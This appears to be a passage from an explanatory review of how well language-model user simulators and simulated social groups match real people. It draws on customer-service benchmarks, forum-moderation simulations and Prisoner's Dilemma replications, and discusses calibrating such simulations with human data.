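A lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that a simulator is more realistic. The assistant succeeded least often with GPT-5.4-mini, which also followed its instructions least often of the seven simulators, in 59.9 percent of conversations. Simulators with the same success rate can also differ in how often they follow their instructions. On the telephone-support tasks, the assistant succeeded 94.7 percent of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4 percent of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7 percent.

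Using several user models can show which conclusions depend on the choice of model. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with people, tested whether a user's participation improves results. On 60 tasks, it replaced the default user model with each of three others. Participation improved results with all four models, but the size of the improvement varied. An evaluator can therefore be more confident that participation helps than in any particular estimate of how much it helps.

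### Calibration for different groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks based on how often GPT-4o as the assistant had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 percent, so the average simulated success rate was 50 percent.

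With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. This differed from its overall success rate with simulated customers by 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The overall difference was smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60 percent of the time.

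Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the levels. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then count as 0 percent. New runs with the same simulator would probably also have produced some successes on the tasks counted as 0 percent.

This problem can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results:

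| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans speaking Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black Americans speaking African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the study adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study recruited participants by race and dialect together, so it can't show that dialect alone caused the gap. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

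Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Instructing the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

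Conversations with real and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2 percent of the failures with real customers to the customer alone, compared with 40.0 percent of those with simulated customers. A developer who studies only simulated failures would therefore see too few of the misunderstandings that real customers cause.

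### When three simulators agree

Several user models can reveal how much a score depends on the simulator, but they can't reveal an error that they all share. The telephone company's assistant has a true success rate of 69.6 percent, because it does so badly with curt or confused callers. Suppose the company tests it with three user models:

| Customers | Share who are curt or confused | Assistant's success rate |
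|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 96.0% |
| Model B | 5% | 92.7% |
| Model C | 10% | 89.4% |
| Real callers | 40% | 69.6% |

The three results lie within 7 points of one another and average 92.7 percent. The company might take this agreement as a sign that the figure is about right, but it is 23.1 points too high. Each result can be written as

measured rate = true rate + shared error + model's own error

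The models' individual errors of +3.3, 0 and −3.3 points average to zero, but the shared error of 23.1 points remains. No weighting of the models can bring the result below 89.4 percent. Adding more models of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose a fourth model makes 60 percent of its customers curt or confused. The assistant's success rate falls to 56.4 percent with this model, and the range of results now includes the true rate. The company learns that its score depends heavily on the customers, but it still doesn't know where in the range the true rate is.

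A small test with people would be more informative. With 100 real callers, the standard error is √(0.696 × 0.304 / 100), or about 4.6 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 23 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

The company can't assume the shared error cancels out when it compares two assistants, because difficult customers lower some assistants' scores much more than others'.

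### Simulators trained on human conversations

The main alternative to mixing ordinary models is to train one on what real users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8B on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model learned to write the user's messages from the conversation so far and a general summary of what the user wanted, and it learned when to end the conversation. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's behaviour.

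The resulting simulated users were more varied. On a measure of how many different words appear in opening messages, UserLM-8B scored 94.6, real users 94.0 and GPT-4o 74.4. In another test, the assistant replied to the user's question by asking the user to answer it. UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role in 94 percent of these cases, and GPT-4o did so in 39 percent.

Naous and colleagues then had three simulators ask GPT-4o for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when it also simulated the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did. They see the lower score as a more realistic estimate, but they had no human users do these tasks, so it could be too low. UserLM-8B conveyed somewhat less of the required information than the other two simulators. In 43.8 percent of cases it also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function.

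The comparisons on τ-bench support this caution. UserLM-8B's index of 62.0 was below that of many ordinary models, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the assistant succeeded 61 percent of the time. The success rate differed from that by 39 points with UserLM-8B as the customer, but by only 9 points with GPT-5.4 Mini without any persona. Training on conversations with ChatGPT evidently doesn't teach a small model to follow a detailed customer-service task.

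Kantharuban and Mueller therefore use human conversations to write instructions for a larger model. Their system, CUE, converts a real conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style, then turns the list into written instructions for the simulator. It can also create new users by generating new lists. The prompt includes eight similar real conversations. The table compares each model with and without these generated users. Coverage ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when simulated conversations have close matches among the human ones, and vice versa.

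| Base model playing the customer | Coverage without CUE | Coverage with CUE | Gap from human success rate without CUE | Gap with CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.63 | 21 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.64 | 0.83 | 9 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.83 | 21 points | 12 points |

CUE made the simulated customers from all three models cover more of the range seen in real customers, but it brought the assistant's success rate closer to its rate with real customers only when Gemini played the customer. An evaluator can therefore get a good deal of variety from one base model and real conversations. Because CUE produces ordinary text, the same simulated customers could also run on several base models, though Kantharuban and Mueller tested each model separately.

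Learned simulators can also affect how good an assistant becomes. In *MIMESIS* (2026), assistants that practised with a learned user simulator scored higher than those that practised with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did so with all nine user models in the final test, none of which had been used in training, so they had not merely adapted to one simulator. However, the nine test users were language models too, so the gain with real people could be smaller.

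## Simulated groups compared with real groups

Simulated customers call an assistant one at a time, but the members of a forum or market also respond to one another. A simulated group can therefore match a real group's totals even when its members respond in ways real people wouldn't. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants the totals. But an evaluator who wants to predict the effect of a new rule also needs realistic responses, because the effect depends on how people respond to the rule.

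### Forum users who repeat or ignore one another

*Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) simulated online discussions to test AI facilitators, language models that join a discussion to keep it civil and productive. In each discussion, seven simulated users continued a real online argument that had escalated. The users' personas came from a dataset based on the US census, and each user had a 30 percent chance of being told to act as a troll. The study used six open models, small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

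Its diversity measure relies on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two comments share in the same order. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both comments. For a discussion with N comments,

diversity = 1 − 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ ROUGE-L(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where the sum covers every pair of comments. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so diversity is 1 minus their average similarity.

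Suppose three users write "the fare is too high", "the fare is quite fair" and "cyclists need safer roads here". The comments about fares share three words in order, so their score is 2 × 3 / 10, or 0.6. The comment about cyclists shares no words with the others, so the other two pairs score 0. The average over the three pairs is 0.2, and the diversity is 0.8. The diversity would be 0 if all three users wrote the same sentence, and 1 if their sentences had no words in common.

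Very low and very high diversity scores are both warning signs. A very low score usually means that the model is repeating itself, and a very high one is suspicious because people in real conversations quote and reuse each other's words. Tsirmpas and colleagues therefore compare the scores of simulated discussions with those of human ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and rises when simulated discussions are either too repetitive or too disconnected. The diversity score counts only exact words, so two users who make the same argument in different words still look diverse.

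Adding personas brought all six models slightly closer to the human discussions. The divergence fell by about 0.04 on average, and from 0.395 to 0.356 for the large Llama model.

Without instructions on how to react, the other users ignored the trolls, which gave a facilitator little to do. When the prompt told users to respond to toxic comments, hostility spread, even in discussions without trolls. The instruction also made the discussions diverge more from human ones in four of the six models. An evaluator who uses the prompt to force one realistic behaviour can therefore make the discussion as a whole less realistic.

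Tsirmpas and colleagues identify the small Qwen model as the closest to people, but the large Qwen model had a lower divergence in all their comparisons of personas, instructions, opening comments and turn-taking.

Each discussion ran on a single model, which played all the users and the facilitator. This saved memory, but it also meant that each facilitator interacted only with copies of itself. The study therefore compares six single-model populations and doesn't test a mixed one. Running the users on different models from the facilitator would avoid pairing facilitators with copies of themselves.

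### Agents that never stay silent

Before each comment, the program let the simulated user reply or stay silent. Four of the six models replied every time. The small Qwen model replied 99.4 percent of the time and the large one 84.3 percent. No one knows the matching figure for people, because there is no record of someone reading a comment and deciding not to answer. But a rate near 100 percent is clearly too high, since many people read forums without posting.

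Mixing these models wouldn't solve the problem, because even a population that ran entirely on the large Qwen model would stay silent only 15.7 percent of the time.

The program therefore has to keep some users silent. In this study, it gave the second-to-last speaker a 40 percent chance of replying and otherwise picked another user at random. This produces believable exchanges between two people, but because the program chooses who speaks, the evaluator can't use the simulation to find out whether a new rule would encourage quiet users to speak.

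The facilitators also rarely stayed silent, whichever facilitation strategy they followed, even though they were instructed to step in only when necessary. The large Qwen model was the only partial exception. Some simulated users complained about the constant warnings, as people on real forums do.

Tsirmpas and colleagues expect this fault to appear with real users too, because it lies in the facilitator and doesn't depend on the simulated users being realistic. This is reasonable, since a forum would use the same kind of model as its facilitator. However, the trolls and the provocative instructions gave the facilitators many reasons to intervene, and no human facilitator handled the same discussions for comparison.

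In the simulations, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.184 without a facilitator and between 0.144 and 0.154 with one. This result depends much more on how users react to being moderated, so it needs to be tested with real people.

The main argument for using such simulations as pilot studies is their low cost. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimate that their final experiments would have cost $16,758 with human participants, $446 with GPT-5.1 and about $10 with small models on an ordinary computer. The human figure is probably too low, because it is based on seven people finishing a discussion of about 30 comments in five minutes. The simulation figures are also too low, because they leave out trial runs that could have multiplied the total by five to ten, but simulation is still far cheaper.

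A pilot is most useful when it exposes a fault. A facilitator that interrupts constantly in simulation probably isn't ready for a human study, and finding this out for $10 saves a lot of money. If the pilot exposes no faults, the evaluator learns much less, because real users may behave in ways that no simulated user did.

### A cooperation experiment repeated with language models

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the people. The players were arranged in a network and played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to defect but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, a player either cooperated with all of their neighbours or defected against all of them. Two neighbours who cooperated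 earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Theory predicted more cooperation on the uneven network, but people cooperated about equally on both. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. In a control condition, the program reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round.

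The simulated players received the same rules and networks. Their prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown", so that the models would be less likely to recognise a famous game. The prompts also told each agent that its neighbours were human, and this changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. Qwen3-32B cooperated the most, and Llama 4 came closest to people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Llama 4 for the rest of the study. The model reproduced the early decline in cooperation, the later stability and the similarity between the two networks when neighbours stayed the same.

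| Network | Neighbours | People: average cooperation | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average cooperation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Grid | Reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven | Fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Uneven | Reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Llama 4's averages were 4 to 9 percentage points away from the human averages. Its simulated players varied less than the human players in all four cases, and in three the standard deviation was less than half the human figure. Qwen3-32B's agents also varied too little. Random temperatures and simple personas, such as being a student or having a particular gender, made little difference.

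The table also shows a simulation error that matters more for policy. On the uneven network, reshuffling the neighbours lowered people's cooperation by 8.3 points but raised Llama 4's by 4.7. An evaluator who used this simulation to predict the effect of breaking up stable neighbourhoods would have got the direction wrong, even though both averages were fairly close. Repeated runs would be needed to confirm the reversal, and Llama 4 got the direction right on the grid.

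### Responding to neighbours

The study then looked at how each player's choice depended on their neighbours' previous choices. Among people with fixed neighbours, the probability of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated. The line was different for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected.

Llama 4's agents also took their neighbours into account, but often reacted more sharply than people. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Twenty repeated runs gave similar curves, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch.

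Some of the original participants had seemed to play at random or without a stable strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the agents with players that chose at random in every round. These players work like a crude second model in a mixture. They cooperate half the time, so if the other agents didn't react to them, the average cooperation rate on the grid with fixed neighbours would rise from 29.1 to 33.3 percent and the standard deviation from 6.9 to at least 10 points, both closer to the human figures.

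In the simulations, the random players improved some measures. With fixed neighbours, the round-to-round changes in cooperation became more like those among people. On the grid, the typical error for agents that had just cooperated fell from 40 to about 26 points, but agents that had just defected still responded in the wrong direction. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distribution of individual cooperation rates moved slightly further from the human one. Random players add variety, but they ignore their neighbours, so they can't correct the way the other agents respond.

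Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used only one language model in each network. Mixing the nine models might have come closer to the human range of behaviour, but the evaluator would still have had to check how the agents responded to their neighbours.

### Models that keep cooperating with strangers

In a smaller study, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested how models respond to a change in circumstances. It compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in pairs. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when their partners changed. Players have little reason to cooperate with someone new each round, but a partner who stays can reward cooperation and punish defection later.

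None of the models showed a drop of that size. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Falcon stayed above 87 percent, and Gemma fell only from 93 to 88 percent. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed, and Microsoft's Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent.

Gao and Raffo ran each model only once per condition, so small differences may be noise. In the version with changing partners, one of the two agents had no memory, unlike the human players. Newer or larger models could also behave differently. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain why none of the five models showed a 28-point drop.

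### Why a mixture that fits today's data can fail tomorrow

These figures show how an evaluator could tune a mixed-model population to human data and still get the wrong answer. Suppose the evaluator combines Qwen and Phi so that they match the human cooperation rate with fixed partners. The share w of agents on Qwen must satisfy

100w + 28(1 − w) = 56.1

which gives w = 0.39. The mixture now matches the human average exactly. The evaluator then uses it to test a policy that breaks up stable partnerships. If the agents keep behaving as they did in the single-model tests, the mixture's cooperation rate becomes 0.39 × 100 + 0.61 × 50, or 69.5 percent. The simulation predicts a rise of about 13 points, when people's cooperation actually fell by 28.

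In general, if the mixing weights stay fixed,

change in the average = Σ wᵢ × (rate after the policy − rate before it, for model i)

Data from before the policy can determine the weights, but not how each model's rate will change. Better weights wouldn't have corrected the prediction in this example either. Gemma's fall of 5 points was the largest among the five models, so under the same assumption no mixture of them could fall by more than that.

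Matching the variance as well as the average wouldn't solve the problem, because both describe behaviour under the old conditions. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, relate this to *equifinality*, where different individual rules can lead to the same overall pattern. Equifinality also affects traditional agent-based models, but a researcher can read and test each of their rules, whereas a language model's rules are hidden in its parameters.

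Personas can overfit in the same way. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives the example of a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. If people given $20 offer between $6 and $9, an agent prompted to offer a random amount in that range will match them perfectly, but the same prompt makes no sense when the sum is $5. An agent prompted to be "self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well and also adapt to the smaller sum. Both prompts would fit held-out offers from the $20 game, so the evaluator has to test them in a different game to tell them apart.

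Manning and Horton simulated human players in a game where players request an amount of money and earn a bonus if they ask for exactly one unit less than their opponent. They wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning and fitted the weights of these prompts to fewer than 200 human choices. For comparison, they fitted prompts with no basis in theory, such as historical figures and personality types. Some of these matched people in one version of the game but failed in others. The strategic prompts carried over better, and in four new games they reduced the prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with an agent that had no special instructions.

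In a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 different games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the fitted agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability as the uninstructed agent to the choices people made. They also beat two standard predictions from game theory.

This is good evidence that a mixture of personas can work in settings it wasn't fitted to. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't test a mixture of base models. It also covers only the opening move in this family of games. In repeated games, people adjust to one another, and Llama 4 got that adjustment wrong in the cooperation experiment.

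### What critics want to see

Critics say most researchers test whether simulated people seem realistic instead of whether they respond as real people would. Of the 35 simulations that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 15 used only subjective validation and another 7 used other methods only to support it. Most studies relied on a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis needed to show which assumptions their results depended on.

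Even comparisons with real data can test the wrong properties. A researcher who simulates a social network to test a ranking algorithm may check that the agents' posts resemble human posts in style, but the algorithm's effect depends mainly on when and how users react to one another. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask for *operational validity*, which means that a model has to be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose, so a simulated forum can be valid for one question but not another.

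*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) applies a similar standard to comparisons between policies. The results should stay the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change, but differ when a real cause changes. The models that cooperated equally with partners and strangers would fail the second requirement. The paper also warns that agents trained on human data may generalise poorly when conditions change, as they do under a new policy.

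Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, add that large-scale checks of a simulated policy are expensive and hard to organise in the real world. They call for simulations to be validated continuously at several levels, from individual agents to the whole system. They also note that a model may recognise an experiment and adapt its answers, whereas researchers can often keep people unaware of a study's purpose. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For instance, a low score in medical diagnosis shows that a model lacks an expert's ability, not that it differs from ordinary people.

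*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) says that many commercial simulated audiences are closed systems that offer little calibration against human data and little information about their uncertainty. The paper argues that simulations should meet strict conditions before they inform policy, partly because good intentions and technical care can't be relied on to stop harmful results from reaching policymakers.

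### Which uses defenders accept

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends the most ambitious goal, producing accurate and verifiable data that researchers could use as if it came from people, and sets out an agenda for reaching it. Other defenders of simulation accept narrower uses that require less accuracy.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes one such use in emergency planning. The officials involved were unhappy with tabletop exercises and traditional models, which made it hard to think through how people's actions affect one another. The study presents simulations as an addition to these tools, to help people discuss what might happen and who should do what. It acknowledges that the results are random and hard to validate, and treats helping users trust the simulations the right amount as a central design problem.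 For this purpose, a simulated crowd that reveals an overlooked possibility is useful even if the evaluator can't say how likely that possibility is.

Taillandier and colleagues rank uses by how much evidence each needs. They see clear value in training games, where the characters mainly have to be believable. They accept exploratory research under four conditions:

- The general pattern appears in repeated runs with different random seeds and temperatures.
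- It survives a rewording of the prompts.
- It appears with several families of models.
- The study ends with a claim that other researchers can test on people.

When the goal is to explain why something happens, they want language models to supply only limited parts of a traditional rule-based simulation. They consider precise forecasts of elections or policy effects currently unsupported. They also suggest replacing the language model with a simple rule fitted to the same data. If the overall results stay the same, the model has added complexity but no explanation.

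To meet the condition about several model families, an evaluator has to run each family separately instead of mixing them in one population. The families can still share an error. For example, all five models that Gao and Raffo tested missed the drop in cooperation.

Critics and defenders disagree most about using simulations for exploration. Larooij and Törnberg point out that simple models, such as Schelling's model of segregation, are useful because a reader can see why the rules produce the result. A simulation built on language models is too opaque for that and hasn't been shown to be realistic enough to make up for it. Taillandier and colleagues agree that the models are opaque, but think a pattern that meets their four conditions is still worth testing on people. Their position seems right for generating ideas, as long as nobody treats the pattern as a finding before that test.

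### Correcting a simulation with human data

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why models' agreement with past experiments isn't enough to confirm a new effect. In one comparison it cites, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

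If an evaluator tests 100 policies, of which 20 work, and both of these maximum rates apply, the simulation shows an effect for about 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that don't. Only about 20 percent of the simulated effects are real, the same proportion as if the evaluator had picked policies at random. In practice the rates vary by model, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects, but a simulated effect on its own is still weak evidence.

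Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for choosing which ideas to test next. For conclusions about people, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

The correction uses people for whom the evaluator has both a real and a simulated answer. Suppose the telephone company wants to know how many customers would accept a callback instead of waiting. In a simulation of 10,000 customers, 80 percent accept. The company then makes the offer to 200 randomly chosen real customers and simulates the same 200. If 60 percent of the real customers and 75 percent of their simulated counterparts accept, the simulation is 15 points too high. Subtracting 15 points from the original 80 percent gives a corrected estimate of 65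 percent.

This method works even if the evaluator doesn't know why the simulation is wrong, but it needs human answers to the actual offer. Data from before the offer existed can't provide the correction. The simulated answers also have to follow differences between individuals fairly closely, or the company gains little precision over using the 200 human answers alone.

If a trial with real people isn't possible, the mixture can be tested on a past change. For example, if a forum once limited how often users could post, its operators could fit the mixing weights to the weeks before the limit, simulate the limit, and compare the predicted change with what happened. A little-known change makes a better test, because a model's training data may include the results of a well-known one. A mixture that gets the past change wrong shouldn't guide the next one. A correct prediction gives the operators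 some reason to trust the mixture on similar limits, but not on a very different rule, such as requiring real names.
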